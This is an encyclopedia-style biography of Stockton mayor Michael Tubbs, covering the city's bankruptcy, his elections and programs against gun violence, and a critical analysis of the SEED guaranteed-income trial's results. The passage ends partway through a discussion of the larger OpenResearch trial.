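# Michael Tubbs: from Stanford to Stockton mayor and guaranteed-income advocate

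## From South Stockton and Stanford to the mayor's office, 1990–2016

Michael Derrick Tubbs (born August 2, 1990) is an American politician and anti-poverty campaigner from Stockton, California. A Democrat, he served on the Stockton City Council from 2013 to 2017 and then as mayor for one term, losing reelection in 2020. While he was mayor, a privately funded trial paid 125 residents $500 a month without conditions, and he has since become one of the best-known American advocates of such payments. In June 2026 he finished fourth in the primary for lieutenant governor of California.

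A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment with no conditions on how people spend it or whether they work. Programs usually aim it at people with low incomes. A universal basic income (UBI) is the same kind of payment made to everyone, so it costs far more. Tubbs and the journalists who cover him often call a guaranteed income a UBI. In *Stockton Mayor Riding Bold Wave of Change*, Tubbs told Solomon (2018) that the coming trial would show what "a universal basic income will mean for up to 100 families", although payments to 100 families in a city of 300,000 are a guaranteed income. He also said that he wanted to reach people in need without running strictly a poverty program, which may be part of why he liked the broader label.

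### Stockton and its bankruptcy

Stockton is a port city in California's Central Valley, east of San Francisco. It was poor by Californian standards before the financial crisis, which hit it unusually hard. Wilson writes in *Stockton Mayor Michael Tubbs on His ‘Calling’ to Turn His Hometown Around* that it had the highest foreclosure rate in the country in 2012. In early 2018, Solomon still put the median household income more than $17,000 a year below that of the rest of California, and unemployment at 7.3%, nearly double the national rate.

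The city government ran out of money too. It filed for protection under chapter 9, the part of US bankruptcy law that covers municipalities, on June 28, 2012 and emerged on February 25, 2015, according to a city statement carried in Caravan News' *Stockton, CA Exits Bankruptcy* (2015). Stockton was the largest American city to have filed until then, with debts of over $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Stockton, Calif., issues checks to creditors in bankruptcy exit*.

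City workers, retirees and taxpayers all gave something up in the settlement. According to the city's bankruptcy lawyers, Orrick (2015), all nine city unions accepted substantial cuts in compensation. Retirees voted for a plan that eliminated about $545 million of their health benefits in exchange for leaving their pensions intact. Voters had already approved a sales tax increase, Measure A, in November 2013, and the plan could not have worked without that money. A federal judge confirmed the plan on October 30, 2014.

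Violence was rising at the same time. Stockton had 62 homicides by early November 2012, passing the record of 58 set the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stockton council candidate never forgot where he came from* (2012).

### Stanford and the decision to go home

Tubbs grew up on the south side of Stockton, and he repeats a few facts about his childhood in nearly every speech and interview. His mother had him as a teenager and raised him alone. He met his father at 12, in prison, and his father told him that for a black man the choice was prison or death. At 15 he found his mother in tears because an employer had again refused her a promotion because she had no college degree. When he ran for lieutenant governor, he put more emphasis on housing, telling Henderson in *You have to be bold* that he had slept in shelters and motel rooms. He told Wilson that his mother's stalled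 career led him to take an interest in basic income and to back a scholarship program as mayor, and that his father's imprisonment made him want to help people coming out of prison.

His high school counselors suggested that he apply only to Sacramento State, a nearby public university, or to a community college. He had a 4.3 grade-point average in an advanced program, and Stanford admitted him in 2008 with a full scholarship. He graduated in June 2012 with a bachelor's degree in comparative studies in race and ethnicity and a master's from the School of Education. Stanford Report, the university's news service, lists the master's as Policy, Organization and Leadership Studies.

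In his second year at Stanford, Tubbs founded a youth advocacy group, Save Our Stockton, and he later helped start a summer academy at the University of the Pacific in Stockton. Nguyen, in *Four students named Truman Scholars*, described him as passionate about ending the "cradle-to-prison pipeline", a campaigners' phrase for the route that takes poor children into the justice system. In April 2011 he won a Truman Scholarship, a federal award for students heading into public service. Ray (2011), in *Stanford boasts largest number of Truman Scholars for 2011*, explained that it was worth up to $30,000 toward graduate study. The foundation gave it to 60 students nationwide that year. Tubbs had talked of using it for law school, but in November 2012 he told Stanford Report, "I plan on getting my PhD from the city of Stockton."

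In 2010, Tubbs interned in the White House office that deals with state and local governments. *Michael Tubbs elected to Stockton City Council with 60 percent of vote* (Ngai, 2012) reports that he worked under Valerie Jarrett, a senior adviser to President Barack Obama, and studied how different cities responded to violence and crime. During the internship, his cousin was murdered in Stockton. Until then, Tubbs had planned to stay away for good. He told Wilson that people where he grew up measured success by whether you had left. After the murder, he asked himself what his own success was worth if the people he loved were still struggling. He talked to community activists, decided that a council seat was the most direct way to act on violence, and thought that even a losing campaign would start a conversation.

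### The 2012 council race

Tubbs began his campaign for the District 6 seat while still a student. The district includes the area where he grew up. The incumbent was Dale Fritchen, a 52-year-old Republican who had held the seat since 2008.

At the time, candidates for Stockton's city council had to live in the district they wanted to represent. The district's voters narrowed the field to two in a June primary, and the whole city voted on every seat in November. *Measure N*, an ACLU of Northern California leaflet supporting a later proposal to let each district choose its own member, argued that a citywide majority could override the choice of black, Latino or Asian American voters in a district. District 6 had only two candidates, so both advanced to November. Tubbs led the primary with 1,932 votes to Fritchen's 1,501, or 56.0% to 43.5%. The Los Angeles Times found only one candidate in Stockton's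 history who had won the district vote and then lost the citywide vote.

A gift from Oprah Winfrey brought Tubbs national attention. They met by chance in April 2012, when she visited Stanford with students from her school in South Africa and Tubbs, who had studied in that country, led a tour. Someone at a luncheon mentioned that he was running for office, and Winfrey gave him $10,000. She said she had supported only two other candidates, Obama and Cory Booker, then mayor of Newark. Her gift was large for a race of this size, but it did not let Tubbs outspend his opponent that spring. The Stanford Daily's *Tubbs receives donation from Oprah Winfrey* (2012) put his total at a little over $30,000 from more than 225 donors, about a third of it from Winfrey, against $36,372 in Fritchen's latest disclosure.

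Fritchen argued that Tubbs was too inexperienced. "It's not the time for on-the-job training," he told the Los Angeles Times, adding that everybody has a story. Fritchen himself had been homeless at 17 and had worked his way through college. He was also the only council member to vote against filing for bankruptcy, so Tubbs could hardly blame him for the filing.

Tubbs won in November by 43,092 votes to 26,617, or 61.8% to 38.2%. About twenty times as many people voted on the seat as in the June primary, because the whole city could now vote on it and the presidential election was on the same ballot. By then he had some establishment support, including endorsements from the daily newspaper, the Stockton Record, and the local congressman, Jerry McNerney. The mood of the city also seemed to favor him, since the incumbent mayor, Ann Johnston, lost that day to Anthony Silva, a Republican and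 former school board president, by 59% to 41%. Tubbs told Wilson that he won because people who had lost hope looked at him and thought of their own children, though he conceded that the Oprah donation "didn't hurt".

### On the council, 2013–2016

Tubbs joined the Stockton City Council in January 2013 at 22, its youngest member ever. When Stanford Report asked what came first on his agenda, he answered "public safety" three times. He wanted the city to adopt Ceasefire, a model for preventing street violence, as soon as possible, and to work with schools and nonprofits to keep young people out of crime.

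Tubbs's clearest individual achievement from these years was the Reinvent South Stockton Coalition, an organization outside city hall. He co-founded it as a civic partnership to address the causes of generational poverty, according to JFK Library's *Michael Tubbs (2019)*. That biography, written to accompany an award, is favorable to him and describes the coalition's purpose more than its results. The council's largest piece of business was the city's bankruptcy, which was filed before he joined. He was one of seven members while the city settled with its creditors, so he shares credit for the exit but has no special claim to it.

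In 2014 police arrested him for driving under the influence, and he pleaded no contest to misdemeanor charges and apologized.

### The 2016 mayoral election

Tubbs announced in September 2015 that he would challenge Silva for mayor. Silva's record made him vulnerable even before any court case. Ballotpedia's *June 7 Election Review* (2016) recounts that he had made violent crime an issue in 2012, that it increased during his term, and that he clashed repeatedly with the council over the budget.

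Eight candidates were on the ballot in the first round on June 7, 2016. Tubbs led with 33.4%, short of a majority. Silva finished second, beating Carlos Villapudua by 1,074 votes out of more than 47,000.

| Candidate | June 2016 | Share | November 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Tubbs | 15,847 | 33.4% | 56,165 | 70.6% |
| Anthony Silva (incumbent) | 12,499 | 26.4% | 23,426 | 29.4% |
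| Carlos Villapudua | 11,425 | 24.1% | – | – |

Silva's legal troubles then came to dominate the campaign. In February 2015, someone had killed a 13-year-old boy with a gun registered to Silva, who said that it had been stolen and that he had not yet reported the theft. On August 4, 2016, between the two rounds of voting, officers arrested him on accusations that he had given alcohol to underage counselors at a youth camp the previous summer and possessed an audio recording of them playing strip poker. Silva maintained that everyone involved was at least 18. He later pleaded no contest to supplying alcohol to people under 21, and prosecutors dropped the remaining charges. He was arrested separately in March 2017, after the election, over money connected with a local children's club.

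Obama endorsed Tubbs on November 2, six days before the runoff, which Tubbs won with 70.6% of the vote. Tubbs added about 40,000 votes to his June total, while Silva added about 11,000. A late endorsement seems unlikely to have produced a gap that large. Silva's arrest and his record on crime look like more important causes, though the returns alone cannot prove it. Two thirds of June voters had chosen someone other than Tubbs, and his landslide was partly a vote against Silva. Stockton voters also removed incumbent mayors in 2012, when Silva won, and in 2020, when Tubbs lost.

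Tubbs was 26, and the record he set is often misstated. Stanford Magazine's *New Title for Tubbs* (2017) called him Stockton's youngest mayor and its first black mayor, and both statements are safe. Wilson and the University of Michigan's *Mayor Michael Tubbs* wrote that no American city with more than 100,000 people had ever had a younger mayor. That statement appears mostly in profiles and biographical notes, none of which lists earlier mayors, so it is best treated as a widely repeated claim. These biographies do not call him the youngest mayor in America, which would mean comparing him with the mayors of every small town.

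### What a Stockton mayor can do

The office he had won carries less power than its title suggests. Stockton has had a council-manager government since 1922, according to Ballotpedia's *Stockton, California*. Under this system, the elected council sets policy and hires a professional city manager to run the city from day to day. The mayor presides at council meetings and represents the city.

Under Stockton's charter, the mayor is one of seven council members and has one vote, so when everyone is present, the mayor needs three colleagues' votes to pass a measure. The council appoints the city manager, city attorney, clerk and auditor, and can dismiss them. The mayor may discuss appointments with the manager but may not dictate them, and may not give orders, in public or in private, to the manager's staff, including police officers.

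Voters have modestly strengthened the mayor's office. According to Stocktonia's *Measure M* (2024), a charter overhaul in 2000 put the city's public information officer under the mayor, although in practice the city manager continued to have a spokesperson too. On the day Tubbs won, voters also approved Measure O, with 57.8% in favor. It guaranteed funding for at least three positions in the mayor's office and required that the mayor's salary exceed that of other council members. It left the city manager responsible for proposing and carrying out the budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Stockton, California, Charter Revisions, Measure O (November 2016)*.

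Tubbs took office on January 1, 2017 with a large mandate but little direct authority. Stockton had the second-highest rate of violent crime in California, according to KQED's *Stockton's Fast-Rising Mayor Michael Tubbs* (2017). He could persuade the council and use his national profile to bring in money from outside the city budget. Private donations funded the cash trial that made his name.

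## Mayor of Stockton, 2017–2021, and the defeat by Kevin Lincoln

Private donors paid for the cash trial, a college scholarship fund and a mentoring program for men likely to be involved in shootings. California added $10.8 million for Rise Stockton, a climate program (Crowder, 2021, *Career Detour*). Fundraising gave Tubbs an impressive list of programs for a single term, but much less control over crime, homelessness and the budget, on which voters would also judge him.

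### Stockton Scholars

In January 2018, Tubbs announced a $20 million gift for college scholarships from an anonymous donor, whom Crowder later identified as the Spiegel Family Fund. Starting with the class of 2019, graduates of the Stockton Unified School District's high schools qualified with a grade average of at least 2.0 (a C), according to the district's *Stockton Scholars*. Under draft terms reported by San Joaquin Magazine, students would receive $1,000 a year at a four-year university or $500 a year at a two-year college or trade school, and would have to complete the federal financial-aid form and apply for at least two other scholarships.

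Tubbs overstated the awards' value when he told ABC10 that tuition and fees would not be a barrier to college for students who did everything right. Four years of payments came to about $4,000, less than one year's tuition at California State University. But small awards let the $20 million gift reach more students, enough for 5,000 at that rate.

The program is still running. University of the Pacific's *Pacific and Stockton Scholars uplift city's students* reports that it has helped more than 4,000 young people, now accepts applications from graduates of any public high school in the city, and also offers mentoring. At that university, Stockton Scholars were nearly 10% more likely than other first-year students to return for a second year. They had all met a grade requirement, though, so some of them might have returned anyway.

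### Two programs against gun violence

Stockton ran two programs for the small number of people behind most of its shootings. The larger one, Ceasefire, uses focused deterrence, which combines offers of help with a warning that police will concentrate on any group that keeps shooting. *Focused deterrence, strategic management, and effective gun violence prevention* (Braga, MacDonald and colleagues, 2024) reports that an analysis of the city's homicides in 2016 and 2017 found that about 75% involved gang members as victims, suspects or both. Members of the gangs most at risk made up less than 1% of the population. Police reviewed shootings every week and ranked gangs by how many they had committed and suffered.

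The city then invited selected gang members to a "safety meeting" with an outreach worker, a senior police officer and an influential local figure, who warned them of the danger they were in and offered services such as job support, housing assistance, cognitive behavioral therapy and tattoo removal. The city also held larger meetings each quarter to give several gang members the same message at once. Between 2019 and 2021 the program reached 1,080 gang members. Only 389 came for an assessment and 192 took up services, so most received only a single warning and closer police attention from Ceasefire.

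The results for individuals were still good. Braga and colleagues compared these men with 1,152 gang members who had no link to the program. Ceasefire was associated with a 39.8% fall in the odds of being shot and a 36.7% fall in arrests for violence. The study was not randomized, and the men in the program were younger on average (25.5 against 30.0). The researchers adjusted for age and criminal history but could not rule out every other difference.

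Tubbs had called for Ceasefire since his first council campaign, but he did not introduce it to Stockton. The city had run versions of it from 1998 to 2002 and from 2006 to 2008, and set up an Office of Violence Prevention in 2014. Police, the city manager's office and community leaders designed the version that was fully in place by 2018.

Advance Peace, the second program, owed more to Tubbs. He and the council endorsed it in January 2018, and a private grant paid for it. *Advance Peace Stockton, 2018-20 Evaluation Report* (Corburn and Fukutome, 2021) explains that staff chose 34 men using crime data, referrals and what outreach workers knew from the street. The outreach workers had been in prison themselves. Each man had a mentor for 18 months, who checked on him daily and helped him write a plan for his life. The program also offered him therapy, paid internships and, if he agreed to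 travel with a rival, trips out of town. After six months he could earn up to $1,000 a month for progress on his plan. By September 2020, 71% of the men had no new gun arrest, but 12% had suffered gunshot wounds during the program and 6% had died from them.

### The 40% fall in homicides

The 40% fall in homicides that Tubbs cites is real, but it covers a single year, from 2017 to 2018.

| Year | Homicides in Stockton |
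|---|---|
| 2016 | 54 or fewer |
| 2017 | 55 |
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 34 |
| 2020 | 56 |
| 2021 (under Lincoln) | 39 |

The counts for 2017, 2018 and 2020 come from Stocktonia's *Homicides in Stockton jump 20% in 2024* (2025), the one for 2019 from CBS Sacramento and the one for 2021 from SFBay (2022). The limit for 2016 is inferred from Stocktonia's ranking of 2024, with 54 killings, as third in a decade behind 2020 and 2017. Killings were therefore unusually high in Tubbs's first year as mayor, which makes any comparison starting from that year look more favorable to him, and they were slightly higher in his last year.

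A flyer from Advance Peace (2019) linked the 40% fall to the program's launch in 2018. This is unlikely because Corburn and Fukutome count the program's effects only from October 2018, after months of hiring and training, and most of that year's fall had already happened by then. They give a smaller figure, a 21% fall in gun homicides and assaults, from 533 in the two years to September 2017 to 419 in the two years to September 2020. They did not compare Stockton with other cities, and Ceasefire was running at the same time.

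In CapRadio's *Stockton Homicides Decrease 40 Percent In 2018* (2019), police chief Eric Jones also cited the department's growth from 318 officers in 2012 to 470 and an increase in tips from residents. Braga and colleagues compared Stockton with 11 other California cities over 26 years. They found fewer homicides than expected while Ceasefire was active, but a weaker effect in 2018–2022 than in the earlier periods. The city's programs probably prevented some shootings, but they cannot explain a 40% fall in one year, and Tubbs personally deserves less credit than the programs do.

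Tubbs deserves only limited blame for the rise in homicides in 2020. In ABC10's *Stockton marks 55 homicides in 2020* (2020), published shortly before the year's last killing, Jones attributed the rise to the stress of the pandemic. City figures reported by Stocktonia show 16 domestic homicides that year, compared with the usual six or fewer. Domestic killings account for at least 10 of the 22 additional deaths, and neither program aimed to prevent them. Between 2019 and 2021, the homicide rate rose by 13.8% in Stockton and by 39.5% in California as a whole.

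### The city's finances

Tubbs has also said that he saved Stockton from bankruptcy, but the previous council decided to file, and the city emerged nearly two years before he became mayor. Crowder notes that Tubbs headed a council committee on the city's financial recovery at the time, so his role went beyond voting.

His claims about the period after the bankruptcy are stronger. He told Crowder that the city laid off no staff and cut no services during the pandemic. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Michael Tubbs on disinformation, racism, and news deserts* (2021), he said that he left a $13 million surplus, and he shares the credit for that with the city manager and the rest of the council.

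The description of Stockton as the "second most fiscally healthy city" comes from Truth in Accounting, a nonprofit that analyzes government accounts. It ranked Stockton second among the 75 most populous American cities in 2018 and sixth in January 2020, with a grade of B. Tubbs has also said the city ranked fourth, which may refer to another year's list. Truth in Accounting takes the money a city has available to pay its bills, subtracts what it owes, including promised pensions and retiree health care, and divides by the number of taxpayers. The ranking does not measure residents' wealth or the quality of city services. Stockton had just shed retiree health benefits in bankruptcy, so it was bound to score well. The ranking also uses accounts from completed years, so the 2018 result mostly reflects what earlier councils did.

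### Immigration and homelessness

Stockton's dispute with the Trump administration over immigration began when the city asked to join a federal program against violent crime. In August 2017 the Justice Department told Stockton and three other cities seeking to join that they first had to show how they cooperated with immigration agents. It asked whether they let agents into their jails and whether they gave notice before releasing people the agents wanted. Stockton had little to offer on either point, because the county sheriff runs the local jail.

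Homelessness did Tubbs more political damage. He worked on it with Governor Gavin Newsom. In *Site That Traffics In Misinformation Fills Void Left By Struggling Newspaper*, he told Fadel that the city "finally had a plan" by the end of his term. The plan came too late to give him much to show voters who passed the encampments every day. Money was also limited, and his chief aide, Daniel Lopez, put the city's homelessness funding at $6.5 million. In December 2020, ABC10 reported that killings among homeless people made up a quarter of that year's homicides.

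### The 2020 election

Eight candidates ran in the first round on March 3, 2020, which some accounts wrongly place in June. Tubbs led without a majority and faced Kevin Lincoln in November (Ballotpedia, *Mayoral election in Stockton, California (2020)*). Lincoln, a 40-year-old pastor and former Marine, had never held office. He was a Republican in a heavily Democratic city, but Stockton's ballots do not show a candidate's party.

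| Candidate | March 2020 | Share | November 2020 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Lincoln | 10,927 | 21.6% | 57,276 | 56.4% |
| Michael Tubbs (incumbent) | 21,016 | 41.5% | 44,206 | 43.6% |
| William Smith | 5,679 | 11.2% | – | – |
| Motecuzoma Sanchez | 5,523 | 10.9% | – | – |
| All votes, including others | 50,605 | | 101,482 | |

The total vote rose from 79,591 in the 2016 runoff, yet about 12,000 fewer people chose Tubbs in November 2020. The drop is less surprising given that Tubbs had never won a majority in a first round for mayor and that Lincoln had none of Silva's legal troubles. Lincoln received two thirds of the votes that the two finalists added between March and November 2020.

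### The 209 Times

Tubbs blamed his defeat on the 209 Times, a social media page named after the local area code. Motecuzoma Sanchez, who finished fourth in the March primary, had started it in 2017. The Los Angeles Times reported on November 6, 2020, three days after the election, that the site had accused Tubbs, often without proof, of misappropriating millions of dollars. According to Ballotpedia, Sanchez told the newspaper that the site went after Tubbs because Tubbs had voted against reopening a library.

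Several of the stories were false. The site alleged that Tubbs had mishandled more than $60 million in homelessness funding, over nine times what the city had received. Lopez said in *Stockton, Calif., Mayoral Race Is Tight Amid Social Media Campaign Against Incumbent* (Ibarra, 2020) that the site had also invented a full-time job for Tubbs in New York. To suggest that the scholarship fund was fake, the site published a tax form showing about $44,000 of spending and asked where the $20 million was, but the form covered the year before the program officially launched. Fadel reported that none of the corruption accusations against Tubbs had proved true.

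In October 2020, as mail ballots went out, another story spread that Tubbs had agreed with Newsom to put a regional homeless center on the county fairgrounds. Tubbs told Columbia Journalism Review that he had not attended the meeting in question and had spent three days getting the state to deny the story.

The site had a large audience for a city of this size. Fadel counted over 100,000 followers on Instagram and over 80,000 on Facebook, while the Stockton Record reached perhaps 30,000 people. There is also some evidence that the site's stories changed minds. Lange Luntao, who had founded an anti-poverty nonprofit with Tubbs, lost his school board seat in the same election. He said neighbors he knew by name told him they liked him but had seen "all this crazy stuff on Instagram" about him.

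Sanchez readily took credit for the defeat, telling Ibarra that his side was "100% responsible." But he and Tubbs both had reasons to exaggerate the site's power, since doing so made Sanchez look formidable and let Tubbs explain the loss without conceding much about his record. Sanchez also said that Tubbs's approval rating had been under 20%, which is hard to reconcile with Tubbs's 43.6% of the vote. Nobody has shown how many votes the site changed, and many of its followers may not have been Stockton voters.

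Tubbs also argued that the attacks were racist, because calling him a thief or lazy played on stereotypes of black men. The site once put his face on a comedy character addicted to crack. Lincoln is also black, with a black father and a Mexican American mother, so a simple refusal to elect a black mayor can't explain Tubbs's defeat. But such stereotypes could still have made false stories about him easier to believe.

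### The unions, local complaints and Lincoln's campaign

The police and firefighters' unions backed Lincoln. Crowder describes them as long-standing powers in Stockton politics and their contributions to Lincoln's campaign as significant, though he gives no amounts. Their support probably helped Lincoln, a newcomer, more than it would have helped a better-known candidate. It gave him money, as well as credibility on public safety in a year when homicides were rising and Tubbs was calling for police reform.

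Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Michael Tubbs lost his bid to return as Stockton mayor* (2020) said Tubbs lost because poverty and homelessness persisted and he seemed more interested in national affairs. During his term he gave a TED talk, campaigned for Michael Bloomberg's presidential bid, founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income and appeared in an HBO documentary about himself, released in the election year. While votes were still coming in, Brian Klunk, a local political scientist, told CBS Sacramento's *Stockton Mayor Michael Tubbs Behind Early In Polls, Political Expert Weighs in* that some residents felt Tubbs had "too much star power". CalMatters (2020) saw the same backlash in the defeats of two other California mayors with reputations beyond their cities. Even supporters told Fadel that he had been less present in Stockton as his fame grew, although they mostly blamed the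 209 Times for his defeat.

Tubbs also misjudged local feeling about closing two city-subsidized golf courses. He thought the financial case was obvious, but he recalled the reaction as "like literally World War III", according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Stockton's pathbreaking former mayor has learned a few lessons about storytelling*.

Lincoln built his campaign on the same complaint, saying that Tubbs's pursuit of national notoriety had led him to neglect his duties and had left many residents distrustful. He published plans on homelessness, public safety and civic engagement, and told Ibarra that the city needed a mayor who would "give everybody a seat at the table". The plans seem to have mattered less than the contrast with Tubbs.

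These explanations reinforce each other, since an invented job in New York is easier to believe about a mayor who already seems to be away a lot. Without the 209 Times, Tubbs would still have faced a credible opponent with union money, visible homelessness and a rising murder count. Those might have been enough to beat him, though perhaps not by 13,000 votes.

Tubbs conceded on November 17, two weeks after election day. He blamed a "four-year misinformation campaign" and later told Crowder that his campaign's fatal flaw was not taking the misinformation seriously. Lincoln thanked him for eight years of service to the city and succeeded him on January 1, 2021.

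## The Stockton guaranteed-income trial and what it showed

The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years from February 2019. In this randomized controlled trial, researchers chose by chance who would receive the money, so that they could attribute later differences between the two groups to the payments. Advocates still quote the encouraging first-year results. Most of the gains faded in the second year, when the pandemic arrived, and the final paper found no statistically significant effect on employment.

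### Origins and funding

Tubbs announced the trial in October 2017 with the Economic Security Project, a group founded the year before to support work on cash payments, according to Basic Income Earth Network (2018). The group gave the first $1 million. Other donors, mostly foundations, brought the budget to $3 million, according to *Guaranteed income increases employment, improves financial and physical health* (2021), a University of Pennsylvania news release. Piedmont Exedra's *Coronavirus pandemic puts a spotlight on Stockton’s guaranteed income experiment* put the budget at $3.8 million, including research and staff. The payments totaled about $1.5 million, so roughly half the budget or more went to other costs.

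In KQED's *Stockton Gets Ready to Experiment With Universal Basic Income*, Tubbs said he felt responsible for finding a way to give residents "a real economic floor", and that the city had overspent on arenas and marinas to attract outside money. Private donations let him try the idea without asking the council of a recently bankrupt city to pay for it. They also gave the main funder, the Economic Security Project, a say through two of the five seats on an advisory board that included Tubbs. The evaluators, Stacia West of the University of Tennessee and Amy Castro of the University of Pennsylvania, had a separate research grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation.

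The trial was also an advocacy campaign. SEED wrote in its design paper that it aimed to prove that "poverty results from a lack of cash, not character", and it recruited some of the recipients to tell their stories to the press.

Accounts of the trial's length differ because the plan changed. KQED first described one year of payments to several dozen families. By August 2018 the plan was 18 months for 100 families, according to the University of Pennsylvania School of Social Policy & Practice (2018), and SEED still promised 18 months when it started paying 125 people. In May 2020, with two payments left, Tubbs announced a six-month extension because of the pandemic, as CityLab's *Stockton Extends its Universal Basic Income Pilot* (2020) reported. Philanthropist Carol Tolan paid for much of the extension. Recipients got 24 months of payments, ending in early 2021.

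### Was it the first?

SEED's staff called the program the nation's first mayor-led guaranteed-income initiative, which seems to be right. Others left out "mayor-led", including CapRadio, which wrongly called it the first program of its type in the country.

Between 1968 and 1982, researchers ran several large American trials of a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as the recipient earns more. About 8,700 people took part, many times more than in Stockton. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) does not count these trials as guaranteed income, because the payment depended on earnings. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries* (Rizvi, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) does include such payments. Even under the stricter definition, Stockton's trial was not the first, since a pilot in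 Jackson, Mississippi, also backed by the Economic Security Project, began in 2018, while Stockton was still preparing.

The older trials led to a long argument about whether such payments discourage work. SEED's design paper said that the payments in those trials had little or no effect on labor force participation. In their final paper on Stockton, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*, West and Castro (2023) acknowledged that the older findings had suggested a negative effect, but thought that people had misinterpreted them and that this had probably stopped American research for decades.

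### Who received the money

The researchers picked 42 census tracts where the median household income was no higher than the city's, $46,033 a year, and mailed invitations to 4,200 randomly chosen homes. Any adult at the address could reply. There was no income limit for individual households, so some recipients could have earned more than the city median.

Many people thought the letter was a scam. Staff sent only 1,200 letters at first, to avoid raising false hopes, and then another 3,000 with handwritten notes. 478 people applied, about 11% of the homes invited. The researchers randomly assigned 131 of them to receive the payments, including a few extras in case others became too ill to continue, and 200 to a comparison group. The recipients had a median income of $1,886 a month, so the $500 increased it by just over a quarter. About 70% were women.

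The money arrived on a prepaid debit card around the 15th of each month, when families had often used up their food benefits. Because extra income can disqualify people from public benefits, SEED obtained a waiver from CalWORKs, California's cash welfare program, offered individual counseling and set up a fund to repay unexpected losses. These safeguards could not protect every benefit, and West and Castro report that this led some people to withdraw and others to ignore the invitation, so the results mostly describe people who had less to fear from losing benefits.

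### Spending, stress and income swings in the first year

*Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports that food made up about 37% of tracked spending from February 2019 to February 2020, followed by general merchandise at 23%, utilities at 11% and car repairs at 9%. Tobacco and alcohol accounted for less than 1%. But recipients withdrew about 40% of the money as cash or moved it to a bank account, and nobody tracked what they bought with it. Interviews suggest they moved the money for ordinary reasons, such as paying rent in cash or distrusting the card.

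The trial's clearest financial result was that recipients became better able to handle an unexpected expense. At the start, 25% of each group could have covered a $400 emergency with cash or a credit card they would pay off in full. A year later, 52% of recipients and 28% of the comparison group could.

The researchers measured anxiety and depression with the Kessler 10, a questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, where a score of 20 to 24 suggests a mild mental health disorder. Recipients improved from 21.3 to 18.4, while the comparison group went from 20.8 to 21.4. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but the first-year report described the effect as small. Recipients also reported more energy and less pain.

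The result on income swings is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured these swings by dividing the standard deviation of each person's monthly income by the average. The first-year report gave figures of 46.4% for recipients and 67.5% for the comparison group. The final paper gives much lower figures, 19% and 26%, but in both versions the recipients' swings were about 30% smaller.

Some of that reduction follows automatically from adding a fixed payment to income. If someone earns $2,000 a month on average with a standard deviation of $500, the measure is 25%. Adding a steady $500 raises the average to $2,500 and lowers the measure to 20%, even if the person's earnings vary as much as before. West and Castro also tested only for a change in the direction they expected. The result would not have reached the usual threshold for significance in a test for a change in either direction.

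### Full-time work

The most quoted result of the trial is the rise in full-time employment, from 28% to 40% of recipients.

| Employed full-time | February 2019 | February 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 28% | 40% | +12 points |
| Comparison group | 32% | 37% | +5 points |
| Recipients minus comparison group | −4 points | +3 points | +7 points |

Full-time work rose by 12 percentage points among recipients, but it also rose by 5 points among people who received nothing, so recipients would probably have gained something without the money. Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of 7 points. Comparing only the final figures would give 3 points, but that ignores the recipients' starting point, which was 4 points lower. The subtraction accounts for both the starting gap and the background rise, provided that the two groups would have followed the same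 trend without the payments. Corinth and Mayhew use the same calculation when a pilot's report doesn't include an effect estimate.

The university's news release said instead that recipients found full-time jobs at "more than twice the rate" of nonrecipients. This ratio of 12 to 5 makes a difference of 7 percentage points sound much bigger. In a group of about 110 people, 7 points is about eight people.

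Interviews offered a plausible explanation. Some recipients cut back on gig work or part-time shifts so they could train or apply for better jobs. One man, whom the researchers call Kent, left a job for an internship because he knew the $500 would keep coming.

The final paper did not confirm the effect. It used a broader definition of employment, which included part-time workers, stay-at-home parents and caregivers, and left out students, retired people and people with disabilities. The trend still favored recipients after one year, but it was not statistically significant. That test covered only 46 recipients and 65 people in the comparison group.

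### The pandemic year

West and Castro analyzed the second year separately because the pandemic had changed everyone's circumstances.

| | Recipients, year one | Comparison group, year one | Recipients, year two | Comparison group, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income swings | 19% | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| Kessler 10 score (lower is better) | 18.4 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 23.1 |
| Could cover a $400 emergency | about 50% | about 30% | about 50% | about 40% |

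The researchers found all three differences statistically significant in the first year and none significant in the second. For emergencies, recipients kept their gains while the comparison group caught up, possibly helped by pandemic relief. For distress, recipients still had the better average in February 2021. But the second-year test held people's February 2020 scores constant, so it mainly measured further improvement, and a benefit that lasted without growing could have been statistically insignificant. Six months after the payments ended, recipients scored 22.0 for distress and the comparison group 21.0, showing no sign of a lasting benefit.

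The paper reports one significant gain in the second year, in physical functioning. The gain is doubtful because the paper's table shows recipients scoring slightly lower than the comparison group, 68.9 against 70.3, on a scale where higher is better.

Some recipients found the money useful during the pandemic. Gregory Gauthier, who earned $13 an hour at an auto dismantling business when he joined the trial, told CalMatters (2023) that it helped his family through a three-month furlough and several weeks of recovery from surgery. Castro told CalMatters that the second year had shown the limits of $500 a month, which was "not a panacea for all social ills".

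Dropout makes the second year even harder to interpret. By the end, only about 55% of recipients and 35% of the comparison group were still responding. The researchers found no sign that people who later dropped out had differed at the outset from those who stayed, but they could not know how those people were doing afterward. If people in trouble were more likely to stop responding, the averages would look too good, and unequal dropout could distort the comparison between the groups. Nearly all the results are also self-reported, and recipients had some reason to speak well of a program that was paying them.

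### Larger trials and the objection about work

Critics of guaranteed income say that it discourages work, because some people will work less when they can afford more free time. A flat payment at least doesn't shrink as people earn more, as a negative income tax payment does. Supporters reply that cash can help people work by paying for child care, transport or training. The Stockton trial found no fall in employment, but it was so small that it could easily have missed a modest one.

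The OpenResearch trial is a much stronger test. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). They randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and the other 2,000 to receive $50 a month. The payments raised household income by about 40%. The researchers used state earnings records as well as surveys, and 96% of participants answered the final survey.

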